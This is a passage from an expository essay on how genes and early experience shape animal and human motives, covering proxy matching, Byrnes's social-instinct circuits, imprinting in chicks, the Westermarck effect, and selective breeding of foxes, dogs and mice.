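Jacob Cannell, who has argued that the brain is a general learning machine, proposes a mechanism he calls proxy matching. A simple innate circuit responds to a cue that stands in for the thing that matters. At a certain stage of development, it trains a learned circuit that is active at the same time, which gradually takes over. The innate circuit can be far cruder than its replacement because it only has to favour the right candidate over the others during that stage. Morton and Johnson's account of how infants come to recognise faces has much the same structure.

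Cannell's clearest example is imprinting. A gosling that hatches beside a person instead of a goose may follow the person. He takes such mistakes as evidence for proxy matching, because a circuit that detected the mother herself wouldn't make them. Turner replied that imprinting depends on direct sensory signals, which he had already accepted. Both points are sound, since the cue is sensory but the gosling becomes attached to a particular individual that its genes don't specify.

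Imprinting may not always need a special cue. *Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes simulated agents that learned from reward and curiosity and developed imprinting when the researchers raised them together. This makes imprinting weaker evidence for Cannell's mechanism, although chicks with no visual experience prefer face-like patterns.

A crude cue also provides an unreliable training signal. One participant in the debate compared it to training a cat detector on photographs labelled by a simple, unreliable program, when only a fifth of the photographs show cats. The detector could become more accurate than its labels only with help from another source. In the brain, that source might be the cortex's general knowledge of what sorts of things exist, which it acquires by predicting sights and sounds.

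Cannell suggests that the brain estimates kinship from how much of the cortex represents a person, because people usually know their relatives best. Genes might be able to use such a measure without any information about what the cortex has learned. But he cites no evidence that the brain measures this, and people can also know a rival or a bullying boss very well.

### Predicting an innate reaction

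The most detailed proposal is Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, last revised May 2026). It starts with innate detectors in the brainstem, such as one for a small, skittering shape. This detector alone would respond only to a spider in view, so Byrnes adds a learned predictor, which receives activity from the cortex and predicts the innate reaction. When the detector fires and the heart starts to race, the person's attention jumps to the spider, and the predictor strengthens its response to whatever the cortex is then representing. Later, the word "spider" alone can produce a prediction strong enough to start the reaction.

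Genes only have to specify which reaction trains the predictor and where the predictor's output goes. They don't have to specify where the concept of a spider will form, because the predictor learns which cortical activity matters. The salt experiment is good evidence that brains can do something like this.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses the same parts to sketch how a toddler might come to trust its family and fear strangers. When an innate detector signals that an adult is close, the child becomes frightened by default, but the steering subsystem holds back the fear if the predictors forecast comfort. They forecast nothing in particular for a new babysitter, so the child is scared, and the predictors learn to forecast fear next time. If the babysitter stays and plays, the fear fades and the predictors learn to forecast comfort instead. The child ends up at ease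 with the people it knows, although no gene specifies who they are. Byrnes isn't sure that children's fear of strangers works this way.

*Social drives 1* (2025) explains that the forecast also has to produce real reward signals. If only a visible spider produced a negative signal, a person who closed their eyes would stop receiving it and would gradually learn that an unseen spider is harmless. If the forecast produces the signal too, a spider behind the sofa remains unpleasant to think about.

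The brother's distress is harder to explain, because a predictor that learns from the woman's own distress has to detect someone else's. Byrnes proposes that this predictor updates only while she pays attention to her own body, so it learns which of her concepts go with her own feelings. He compares it to a linear probe, a simple detector that AI researchers train to read a concept from a network's internal activity.

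When she sees or thinks about another person, an innate "social attention reflex" briefly turns her attention away from her own body. If a concept of distress is active at that moment, it probably concerns the other person. The reflex also opens a gate that passes the predictor's output to the steering subsystem as a sign that someone else is suffering. The predictor isn't updating then, so it doesn't learn to ignore her brother's distress just because her own body is fine.

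The steering subsystem can then turn the other person's apparent feeling into a reward. Byrnes's circuit amounts roughly to

reward = importance × relationship × apparent pleasure,

where importance is how strongly the encounter arouses her, relationship runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and apparent pleasure is negative for distress. If importance is 2 and her brother's apparent pleasure is −3, the reward is −6 and she feels bad for him. The same distress in an enemy would give +6, which is schadenfreude. Byrnes suggests that people move towards the friend end of the scale when good things, such as food, come from them. Most relatives would therefore have an early advantage.

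Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors but considers his account of compassion speculative and has kept changing it. The first published version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* had a "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same species) flag instead of the reflex. In May 2026 he rewrote much of the explanation to remove errors.

He believes that the brain reads other people's feelings in roughly this way partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. This is a weak reason, since several other proposals exist. Rats will free a trapped companion if they are friendly towards it, which fits his circuit, but he notes that they might simply find certain squeaks rewarding. Nobody has found the neurons for the social attention reflex. To find them, he suggests locating the brainstem's face detector and tracing where its signals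 go, but researchers still disagree about where that detector is.

### Miller's objection

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks Turner's argument misunderstands evolution. Genes build hearts, spines and retinas without access to a design of the finished organ. A mutation changes the organ slightly and spreads if the animals that carry it do better. Miller sees no reason why a fear of death couldn't evolve in the same way. Thousands of genes might interact to produce it, even if nobody can imagine how. He also cites the heritability of values as evidence, but a heritable value need not be innate.

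Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope replied that their argument limits only how genes can produce an outcome, just as chemistry limits how a cell can work without preventing it from working. Selection can favour people who look after their families, and development must then produce that care somehow. They doubt only that it does so with a fixed circuit that detects thoughts about family. Another commenter contrasted the blink reflex, which genes can build as a brainstem circuit that is ready at birth, with the desire for dollar bills, which nobody is born with.

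This reply works against the comparison with hearts, because a heart doesn't have to connect to anything whose position depends on what the animal has learned. The immune system, which Miller also mentions, is a better comparison. People can make antibodies against viruses that didn't exist when their genes evolved. Immune cells produce a huge variety of antibodies, largely at random, and the cells whose antibodies fit the virus multiply. So genes can produce a precise response to something they don't describe, as Miller says, but they do it indirectly, through trial and selection within a lifetime, which is the kind of mechanism Turner expects.

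### Which claims evidence can test

Some of the disagreement is about words. Ngo pointed out that what one person calls a roundabout method, another may call direct specification. He found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Turner's view or only with how Turner had presented it. The probabilities are also hard to test because it isn't clear which mental events would count, or how many.

Examples of successful adaptations can't settle the question either. Miller points out that jumping spiders have extra eyes for spotting predators behind them, and that many animals have adaptations that keep them from dying. Turner imagines frogs that have learned a certain current is dangerous, although it has no distinctive look or feel. If genes couldn't make frogs avoid that current, biologists might never notice, because they would still see frogs avoiding many other dangers.

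A commenter proposed looking for a gene whose only noticeable effect is on how its carriers think about something specific, such as seeking power. Finding one would be strong evidence that genes have fine control over that concept, whatever the mechanism. But it would be very hard to show that the gene affected nothing else.

Mistakes are more useful evidence for now. A circuit connected to the concept of a suffering person should respond whenever someone believes that a person is suffering, and at no other time. Yet, as Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1*, people can feel sorry for a teddy bear and feel little for a person they know is suffering but have come to see as less than human. This counts against a direct circuit but doesn't favour one indirect route over another, because stored examples, proxy cues and learned predictors would all make these mistakes. To tell the indirect routes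 apart, researchers would need to control which cues a young animal encounters and when, then test what it values as an adult.

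## How does experience at a set age fix attachments and aversions?

Experimenters have controlled the early cues that chicks, lambs and goat kids encounter, and an animal's age can matter as much as the cue. A critical period is a stage of development when an experience has a lasting effect that it doesn't have at other ages. Many researchers now prefer "sensitive period", because these periods often start and end gradually and some treatments can change when they start or end.

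### What opens and closes the period in chicks

In the 1930s Lorenz described filial imprinting in goslings. Those that saw him first after hatching followed him instead of their mother. He believed that a bird could imprint only in a critical period soon after hatching and that the attachment was permanent.

In laboratory chicks, the critical period lasts about three days. Researchers usually hatch the chicks in darkness, show each one a rotating, brightly lit object for an hour or two, and later let it choose between that object and an unfamiliar one. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, gives the usual measure:

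preference score = 100 × approach towards the familiar object ÷ total approach

A chick with no preference scores 50, and a strongly imprinted one scores close to 100. Chicks kept in the dark until their fourth day and then given the same training form no clear preference.

A thyroid hormone called T3 opens the sensitive period for imprinting. Its level in the chick's brain rises during the last days in the egg, peaks around hatching and is low again by day five. Training brings more T3 into the brain, and imprinted chicks had 1.7 times as much there as chicks kept in the dark. A drug that stopped the body from converting another thyroid hormone into T3 impaired imprinting. An injection of T3 half an hour before training let chicks imprint on day four or day six, after the period had closed. Caffeine, dopamine and testosterone did not have this effect, so T3 wasn't simply making the chicks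 more alert.

The T3 injection no longer worked on day eight, so a shortage of T3 can't be the only thing that ends the imprinting period. In *GABA-A and GABA-B Receptors in Filial Imprinting*, Aoki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) studied two types of receptor for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical. Between day one and day five, type B receptors become scarcer in the chick's forebrain and type A receptors become more common. Blocking type B on day one suppressed imprinting. On day four, either stimulating type B or blocking type A let chicks imprint without extra T3. Genes can apparently time the period through a hormone that peaks at hatching and receptors whose numbers change over the next few days.

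The timing also depends on what happens before hatching. *Hatching the Cleidoic Egg* reports that a drug injected into the egg a week before hatching left chicks short of thyroid hormone, and that these chicks later showed a much weaker preference for the object they had trained on.

Imprinting can end the sensitive period in which it occurs. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, explains that a chick attached to one object avoids others, so it appears unable to learn about them. After long exposure to a second object, however, chicks came to prefer it. This contradicts Lorenz's view that imprinting can't be undone, but chicks tend to go back to the first object later, which supports his view that the first attachment is special.

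T3 also affects the timing of an unlearned preference. In *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) showed chicks two moving discs, one with a steady speed and one that changed speed, as animals do. Day-old chicks preferred the one that changed speed, but the preference was gone by day three. Blocking T3 removed it on day one, and injecting T3 on day three restored it in females but not in males. It would make sense for one hormone to time both this preference and imprinting, since the preference helps chicks imprint on the right animal.

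### An innate bias and a learned memory

Gabriel Horn and Patrick Bateson, working with McCabe at Cambridge, looked for where a chick stores its memory of the object. They gave chicks a radioactive ingredient of RNA, a molecule that cells need to make proteins, and measured where the brain used it. Chicks that had learned more used more of the ingredient in one small region of the forebrain, now called the IMM, which is in the bird's counterpart of the cortex.

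Destroying the IMM on both sides of the brain before training prevented imprinting. Horn and McCabe compared several such experiments and found that the damage eliminated preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders, but chicks trained with a stuffed jungle fowl, the presumed wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, kept part of their preference.

The stuffed fowl evidently attracted chicks for some reason that did not depend on memory. To find it, Mark Johnson and Horn took the model apart and showed the pieces, in various arrangements, to chicks that had never seen a hen. The head and neck attracted them, and later work narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and beak. The bias is crude, since the chicks also approached a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, a predator. It doesn't appear in chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator, but a little handling is enough to bring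 it out.

McCabe notes that a drug that damages the brain's noradrenaline system also impaired imprinting without affecting the bias. The bias and the memory therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms. However, the lesions and the drug might both have spared the bias only because it is harder to disrupt. The evidence would be stronger if another treatment removed the bias and left the learning intact.

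The IMM also lets a chick tell one hen from another. After more than three hours with one stuffed fowl, chicks preferred it to a second fowl with similar plumage, but chicks without an IMM did not. Such a chick would probably still approach hens, but it could not learn which one was its mother.

Researchers have also created a preference in chicks by electrically stimulating the IMM. They stimulated it for five hours, at 1.5 bursts per second in some chicks and 4.5 in others. When the chicks later had a choice between two flashing lights, they went to the one that flashed at the rate they had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain instead had no such effect.

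Genes thus seem to set the age at which a chick learns, the cue that draws its attention and its response of staying close, while experience supplies the object. Imprinting therefore fits Cannell's idea of a crude cue that trains its own replacement. The object can be as arbitrary as the blue LEGO block that Aoki and colleagues used. Birds can also imprint on an abstract relation between objects. Ducklings that had imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape later preferred a new matching pair to a new pair of different objects.

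A chick also needs sleep at the right time to keep what it has learned. Chicks that could rest between five and eleven hours after training began had an average preference score of 85 the next day. When researchers disturbed chicks' sleep during those hours but not during the next six, the average was 56, which is close to no preference.

### Lambs raised by goats

Early experience can also influence which animals an individual later wants to mate with, which biologists call sexual imprinting. Lorenz described it in birds, but many doubted that anything so inflexible would happen in mammals until the neuroscientist Keith Kendrick tested it in sheep and goats. For *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (1998), Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues cross-fostered the animals, so that goats raised lambs and sheep raised kids. There were 21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*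 (1998).

*Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* (Kendrick, 2002) explains how the team tried to isolate the mother's influence. The fostered animals grew up in mixed flocks, so they always had contact with their own species, and some also had a foster sibling of that species. Ordinary lambs and kids grew up in the same flocks with their own mothers.

As adults, the fostered animals could choose between tethered males and females of both species. Males almost always chose to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species, and having a sibling of their own species made no difference. Fostered females' preferences shifted in the same direction but less strongly. Animals raised by their own mothers chose only their own species, although they had seen both since birth. The fostered animals showed similar preferences for photographs of faces.

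The team then moved the fostered animals into flocks of their own species. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reported that the males' preferences had hardly changed after three years. Within one to two years, the females would mate only with their own species. They kept some social interest in females of the foster species, so the 1998 paper slightly overstated the change when it called the mother's influence on females "totally reversible".

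Castrating males within two days of birth did not remove the effect. When these males later received testosterone for a short time, they had the same mating preferences as intact males. The sex difference therefore probably comes from hormones acting on the brain before or very soon after birth, rather than from adult testosterone.

In the experiment, being raised by ewes made male goats sexually prefer sheep, but they still preferred females to males. This resembles the human reassignment cases, in which genetic males raised as girls grew up attracted to females. Fostering also led lambs and kids to play and groom like the foster species, but it hardly changed how they climbed, called and browsed.

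But the experiment is weaker evidence for a critical period than it seems. All the animals changed mothers at birth, so the results show that early rearing has lasting effects in males, but not that the same rearing would have failed at six months. Kendrick also reports that fostered males would mate with their own species when they had no other choice, so it kept some appeal for them.

It is unclear whether anything similar happens in people. Kendrick cites studies in which people tended to have partners with the same hair and eye colour as their own parents, but inherited tastes could produce the same pattern, so adopted children would be a better test.

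### The Westermarck effect

Animals that learn from their families what a mate should look like risk choosing a close relative. Bateson found that Japanese quail avoid this by preferring mates that differ slightly from the birds they know. Given a choice, they preferred first cousins to the birds they had grown up with.

In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together as young children tend to lack sexual interest in each other as adults, or to be actively averse to it. This is called the Westermarck effect. For most of human history, children who shared a household were usually siblings, so growing up together would have been a good cue for kinship. If people rely on this cue, unrelated children who grow up together should also show the effect as adults.

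Israeli kibbutzim, which were collective farming communities, provided a test. The community raised children of about the same age together in a children's house from early infancy, and nobody forbade them to marry each other. In 1971 Joseph Shepher studied all 65 adolescents and adults of the second generation in one kibbutz and found no marriages or sexual relationships between members of the same peer group. He also found no marriages within a peer group among 2,769 marriages of second-generation adults across all kibbutzim, according to the abstract reproduced by PsychTable.

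Luo (2011) qualifies that figure in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, pointing out that Shepher's data included 14 marriages between people who had at some time belonged to the same group. Eight of these couples had joined the same group only after the age of six, and Shepher concluded that the critical period was the first six years. Luo notes that 12 of the 14 couples were together only after the age of three, so the same data could equally support a critical period of three years, though either conclusion depends on a handful of couples.

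It is also hard to know how many such marriages to expect by chance. Suppose each person had four possible partners in the peer group and chose at random from 100 people overall. The expected number would be

2,769 × 4 ÷ 100 ≈ 111 marriages.

With 1,000 possible partners, only about 11 marriages would be expected by chance, so 14 marriages would be no evidence of avoidance. Young people from kibbutzim met many outsiders, for example during military service, so 1,000 is not an absurd figure.

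### Brides who grew up with their husbands

In Taiwan, some families used to adopt a young girl and raise her with their son, whom she later had to marry. These couples make a better test than the kibbutz peers because they couldn't choose to marry someone else. In *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction*, the anthropologist Arthur Wolf (1970) used household registration records to compare these "minor marriages" with marriages in which the bride and groom met as adults. He found that women in minor marriages had fewer children and were more likely to divorce or to avoid their husbands in favour of other men.

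An adopted bride might have been unhappy for other reasons. She may have resented the family that took her in, or the couple may have disliked an arrangement that carried little prestige. Wolf's best reply came from later work on the age at which the girls arrived. Luo explains that the later a girl joined the household, the more children she had, and that the trend was much smoother for girls who arrived after the age of three. Wolf took this as evidence that the first three years matter most. Prestige alone can't explain the trend, because these girls all entered the same kind of marriage. Poor feeding in infancy might explain some of it, if families fed adopted babies less than their own and this later reduced their fertility.

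Fertility is also an indirect measure of attraction. In the later *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, Wolf uses fertility and a specially constructed fertility/divorce index, and asks whether the effect is stronger in women, as the sexologist Havelock Ellis suggested in 1932. Both measures describe couples, and either partner's reluctance could lower fertility.

### Which cues identify a sibling

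Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides studied feelings more directly by asking people about their own siblings. They proposed that the brain uses at least two cues to estimate whether another person is a sibling. One is seeing one's own mother care for that person as a newborn. The other is the number of years the two lived together while growing up. In their account, a stronger estimate that someone is a sibling makes a person more willing to help them and more averse to sex with them.

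Only an older child can see its mother with a newborn sibling, so a younger child has to rely mainly on years of shared residence to recognize a sibling. Lieberman and her colleagues found that the newborn cue was stronger, and they saw no need to assume a critical period. Siblings all learn that incest is wrong, so a taboo alone would not easily explain why the aversion varies with these cues.

Luo tested for a critical period among Chinese university students. Out of 1,163 participants, he analysed the 322 whose only sibling was of the opposite sex. They read a story about an adult brother and sister in a consensual sexual relationship and rated their disgust and how comfortable they would be around the couple. Luo combined the ratings into an aversion score from 2 to 14. He reasoned that siblings less than three years apart would have had more intense contact in early childhood.

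| Participants | Average score, siblings less than three years apart | Average score, siblings more than three years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Older brothers | 9.18 | 10.22 |
| Older sisters | 9.24 | 9.07 |
| Mostly younger sisters | 9.08 | 8.95 |
| Mostly younger brothers | 9.85 | 7.15 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it remained so after Luo allowed for the total time the siblings had lived together. He had predicted this pattern because he expected older siblings to rely on the newborn cue, and women to be so sensitive to shared childhood that the age gap would make no difference. But that expectation also means the result for younger sisters can't count against the hypothesis. The support comes from 75 men, and the age gap between them and their siblings is only a rough guide to how they spent their early years.

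Other tests gave mixed results. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that time spent living with a same-sex sibling affected disgust and moral judgement, but time with an opposite-sex sibling did not show this pattern. The theory predicts an effect from the opposite-sex sibling, although this part of the study had little data. The aversion can also fail altogether. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* notes that siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do.

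### What kibbutz members remembered

The most direct challenge to the Westermarck effect came from interviews with adults who had grown up in communal peer groups on kibbutzim, which Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai published in 2009. Many remembered being attracted to peers, and almost none described any sexual aversion. Attraction varied with the person's gender, how cohesive the group was, how open the kibbutz was about sex and how many other potential partners there were.

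These differences suggest another explanation for the marriage records. In a close-knit group, a romance could threaten friendships that everyone depended on, so people might have been attracted to each other without acting on it. Critics replied that children had begun to sleep at their parents' homes by the 1970s, which would have weakened the effect. Shor and Simchai answered that everyone in their sample had lived in the full communal system until at least age six, by which time the effect should have been in place.

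In 2012 Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed people who had grown up in kibbutzim and reached a different conclusion. The longer participants had lived with their peers, the more generous they were towards them and the stronger their aversion to sex with them. People who had lived longer with opposite-sex peers also judged sex between peers to be more wrong. The kibbutz had no rule against it, so they probably didn't learn this judgement from one.

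The two findings are compatible if the effect is modest. Years of living together could reduce attraction on average and leave many people attracted to someone in their group. The surveys measured how feelings varied with time together, while the interviewers asked whether people had felt any attraction. Memories of youth are also unreliable, and people asked to imagine sex with an old friend may report more distaste than they felt when they were young.

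Childhood association probably reduces sexual interest, and the Taiwanese trend is the best evidence for this, but Westermarck's stronger claim of a general aversion looks doubtful. The evidence for a critical period is even weaker. An effect that builds up with each year of shared residence would explain most of the same results without a critical period.

### Children who left institutions

Human infants also become attached to particular caregivers. Researchers would not deliberately deprive a child of one, but many young children in Romania already lived in institutions. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, tested whether moving to a family would help them. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions at an average age of 22 months (range 6 to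 31). They drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to trained foster families and which would continue with the usual care. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison.

In the institutions, one caregiver looked after about 12 children, according to *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*. Children who grow up this way can develop attachment problems. Some are inhibited and rarely turn to anyone for comfort, while others are disinhibited and readily approach or go off with strangers. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that inhibited symptoms in the Bucharest children decreased when their care improved. Disinhibited symptoms decreased more slowly, and earlier placement in a foster family was associated with a greater reduction. Some effects of the move lasted a long time. *Foster Care Leads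 to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that at 16, those assigned to foster care were less irritable than those assigned to the usual care.

The decrease in inhibited symptoms suggests that children can still begin to seek comfort from a new caregiver at around the age of two. If there is a critical period for this, it is much longer than a chick's, or at least its end is much less final. As in chicks, experience determines which individual the child becomes attached to. Foster families differed from institutions in many ways, including the attention, conversation and stability they offered, so the trial can't show which cue causes a child to become attached.

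Children were randomly assigned to foster care or the usual care, which makes the comparison between the two unusually trustworthy. The effect of age is less certain because the age at which children moved was not randomized. Children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution, so their slower recovery could mean that a critical period was closing, or simply that more deprivation does more harm. In chicks, the T3 injection helps to separate these explanations because it restored imprinting in birds that had spent just as long in the dark as those that failed to imprint. Researchers have no comparable treatment for children.

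## What does selective breeding show about genes and motives?

Male lambs raised by goats grow up to prefer goats, so upbringing can change what an animal wants. To test whether genes can too, breeders can keep upbringing much the same, choose which animals become parents, and see whether what the animals want changes over the generations.

### Predicting the change

The breeder's equation predicts how far a trait will shift in one generation:

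R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. The response, R, is the offspring's average minus that same population average. Heritability, h², includes only genetic effects that add together, because parents pass these on reliably.

Guide dogs make a convenient example, because fear is a common reason for them to fail their training. *Holding back the genes* gives the heritability of fear in these dogs as 0.46. Suppose a breeder scores fear from 0 to 100, the average dog scores 50, and the dogs chosen as parents average 40. Then S is −10, and

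R = 0.46 × (−10) = −4.6,

so the next generation should average 45.4. The puppies keep less than half of their parents' advantage because the rest came from things like upbringing and luck. Five such generations would bring the average down to 27 if the heritability stayed the same, though it often falls as selection uses up genetic variation.

The equation assumes that offspring resemble their parents only because of genes. But a calm mother might also make her puppies calm by the way she raises them, which would look the same as a response to selection. Cross-fostering can rule this out, and transferring embryos between mothers also removes the influence of the genetic mother's womb.

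### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start, described how the team chose which foxes to breed. Every month until a cub was six or seven months old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. Cubs in the least tame class fled or bit, and those in the tamest class wagged their tails and whined. About 5% of males and 20% of females became parents, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. The team did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people.

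By the sixth generation, some cubs were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters, so the team added an "elite" class for them. Trut reported that this class contained 18% of cubs in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70% to 80% by the late 1990s.

The breeder's equation predicts change this fast. Trut put the heritability of the foxes' reaction to people at about 0.35. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males and top 20% of females together average about 1.73 standard deviations above the mean. Breeding from them would raise average tameness by 0.35 × 1.73, or about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. After ten generations, the average fox would be tamer than almost any fox in the first generation. Real progress was probably slower, partly because the team brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

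From about 1970, the team bred a second line for aggression towards people. Both lines lived on the same farm, so captivity alone can't explain the difference between them. Trut also swapped newborn cubs between tame and aggressive mothers and transplanted embryos between the lines. She reported that the cubs behaved like their genetic parents.

*The domestication of the larynx* notes that researchers have since repeated the experiment with wild-caught rats. In 2008 Frank Albert and colleagues cross-fostered rats from a tame line and an aggressive line and found that the mother's care after birth did not cause the difference in behaviour.

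In 2018 Anna Kukekova and colleagues published the red fox genome and compared ten tame foxes, ten aggressive ones and ten ordinary farm foxes. They found 103 regions where the groups differed by an unusual amount or where one group had lost much of its variation. One region contained *SorCS1*, a gene that helps move receptors to the junctions between neurons. Because the differences were spread across so many regions, tameness probably depends on many genes. But gene frequencies also drift by chance in small breeding populations, so some of these regions may have nothing to do with behaviour.

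### Were the first foxes already tame?

In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that Belyaev's foxes descended from foxes on Canadian fur farms, including some on Prince Edward Island, and were not taken from the wild. *Fear and Foxes* explains that these foxes had beautiful fur and could breed in captivity, and that DNA evidence supports the Canadian origin. Accounts differ on how much breeding preceded Belyaev's experiment. *Human Social Evolution* says the foxes had been in captivity for about 50 years, while *Being a Dog* describes more than 50 generations of selection for docility. Fifty years seems more plausible, since foxes breed once a year and fox farming began only in the late nineteenth century.

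Lord mainly criticised the "domestication syndrome", the idea that selecting for tameness alone also produces floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. Her criticism weakens that idea more than it weakens the evidence about behaviour. Most of the foxes Belyaev started with were still fearful or aggressive when people approached, and the tame and aggressive lines later came to behave very differently. But the experiment doesn't show that ten generations are enough to make a wild fox friendly, because Belyaev's foxes were already somewhat tamer than wild foxes when it began.

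### Why breed predicts little about one dog

People have bred dogs for different jobs for much longer. *Highly heritable and functionally relevant breed differences in dog behaviour* (MacLean, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues, 2019) combined owners' answers about more than 14,000 dogs from 101 breeds with genetic data from other dogs of the same breeds. Heritability across breeds averaged 0.51 for 14 behavioural traits, and was 0.73 for trainability, 0.68 for aggression towards strangers and 0.62 for chasing. On average, these estimates were about five times as high as earlier ones from within single breeds.

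Three years later, Morrill, Hekman and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*. They surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, about half of them purebred, and obtained DNA from 2,155 of the dogs. Among purebred dogs, breed explained only about 9% of the differences in behaviour between individuals, ranging from 3% to 25% depending on the trait.

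Both results can be right because they measure different things. MacLean and colleagues used average genetic data for each breed, so their estimate depends on whether genetically similar breeds behave alike. We can learn little from it about how much two dogs of the same breed differ.

Suppose a trait has a variance of 100, with 9 coming from differences between breed averages and 91 from differences among dogs of the same breed. Genes could account for all of the 9. The standard deviation would be 3 points between breeds and about 9.5 within them. A 6-point gap between two breeds' averages would be large compared with the usual spread between breeds, yet a random dog from the higher-scoring breed would outscore one from the other only about 67% of the time. In Morrill's survey, 40% of golden retrievers scored in the top quarter for sociability with people, compared with 22% of mixed-breed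 dogs. Golden retrievers were more likely to be very sociable, but 60% of them still scored below the top quarter.

Owners' beliefs about breeds might also affect how they rate or treat their dogs. To reduce this problem, Morrill and colleagues studied 1,002 dogs that had less than 45% of their ancestry from any one breed, because people are poor at guessing the ancestry of such dogs from their looks. Dogs with more border collie ancestry responded better to commands, as the breed's reputation suggests. Labrador ancestry had no detectable effect on sociability with people, although owners of purebred Labradors rated their dogs as unusually sociable.

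The two teams disagree about selection. MacLean and colleagues concluded that it had acted on all 14 traits they studied. Morrill and colleagues found that 39% of the genome regions linked to physical traits differed unusually between breeds, compared with 7% of those linked to behaviour. They think that breeders have selected mainly for looks since modern breeds began less than 160 years ago, and that most behavioural differences are older. They accept that weaker selection on behaviour might not show up in their data. *Natural Born Detourers* (2025) notes that many readers took Morrill and colleagues' study as proof that breeds have almost no inherited differences in behaviour, which goes well beyond the results.

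Newer studies compare dogs within a single breed. Alex, Gennotte and colleagues (2025), in *GWAS for behavioral traits in golden retrievers*, used the same questionnaire as MacLean and estimated the heritability of trainability at only about 5%, compared with about 66% for fear of things such as traffic and loud noises. The low figure for trainability may simply mean that golden retrievers vary little in the genes that make some breeds more trainable than others.

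In *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog*, Marinescu, Svartberg and colleagues (2026) used a standard test scored by trained raters rather than owners' opinions. Some breeders have selected German shepherds for work and others for shows, and the two types were already distinct by 1909. Among 373 dogs, the working type was more playful, bolder and keener to chase toys. Earlier estimates put the heritability of boldness in such tests at up to 0.25, high enough for selection to change it within a few generations. But people who choose working dogs may also raise them differently, and the researchers did not swap puppies between the two kinds of owner to test for this.

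### Sheepdogs and the hunting drive

Herding suggests that selection can redirect a drive as well as strengthen it. Wolves hunt in a sequence that includes watching, stalking, chasing, biting and killing. A good sheepdog watches, stalks and chases sheep without harming them. Breeders could produce this behavior by making some parts of the existing sequence easier to trigger and others harder, without creating a new desire to keep sheep together.

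*Domestic dog lineages reveal genetic drivers of behavioral diversification* (2022), by Emily Dutrow, Elaine Ostrander and colleagues, looked for genes involved in behavioural differences between dogs, using DNA from more than 4,000 dogs and wild relatives and surveys of more than 46,000 dogs. It identified ten main lineages and found that most of the differences between them lay in DNA that regulates genes rather than DNA that codes for proteins. In sheepdogs, many of the relevant genes help guide axons, the long fibres through which neurons send signals, to their targets, so selection may have changed how some of the brain's circuits connect. Many of the variants also occur in modern wolves, according to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, so breeders seem to have worked largely with existing variation.

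Science Media Centre's *Herding dogs’ genetic pawprint* describes a 2025 study in which Jeong and colleagues compared the genomes of 12 herding breeds with those of 91 other breeds. One gene that stood out was *EPHB1*, which belongs to a family that helps guide axons. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that working border collies had a distinct version of *EPHB1* associated with chasing and biting. In Cosmos' *That dog herds ducks, kids, just about anything*, Jeong called the evidence for selection "suggestive, not conclusive".

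### Mice bred to run

A dog that chases sheep might enjoy the chase or might just be good at it. Experiments on mice have tried to separate motivation from ability. In 1993 Theodore Garland and colleagues began breeding four lines from the mice that ran furthest on a wheel, and four other lines from parents chosen without regard to running. The selected lines eventually ran nearly three times as far per day as the others, mainly by running faster.

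Selection had also increased their endurance, so the extra distance doesn't prove that they wanted to run more. In 2003 Justin Rhodes, Garland and Stephen Gammie let mice run for six days, then kept half off the wheels on the seventh. Among the mice kept off, the selected ones had more activity than the controls in the striatum, the front of the cortex and part of the hypothalamus. None was running, so exercise itself could not have caused the difference. Ritalin, which raises dopamine levels, made control mice run more and selected mice run less. Both results suggest that breeding had changed the brain's motivational systems as well as the body.

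A more direct test is to make the animal work for the activity, as in the experiment that showed male mice want to fight. Terry Belke and Garland trained mice to press a lever for a chance to run. When the reward was 90 seconds on the wheel, almost all the control mice completed a session of 20 rewards, but few of the selected mice did. When the reward was 30 minutes, almost all the mice in both groups did. Breeding had apparently not made every run more attractive, and may have made short runs less rewarding. This makes sense because Garland's team chose parents by how far they ran in a day, which could favour mice that find long runs rewarding even if they care little for short ones.

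### Parenting in two species of deer mice

Natural selection has produced similar differences between closely related species. Oldfield mice are monogamous and both parents care for the young, while male deer mice mate with several females and do much less for their pups. The two species can interbreed in the laboratory, so Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues could look for the genes behind the difference (*The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, 2017).

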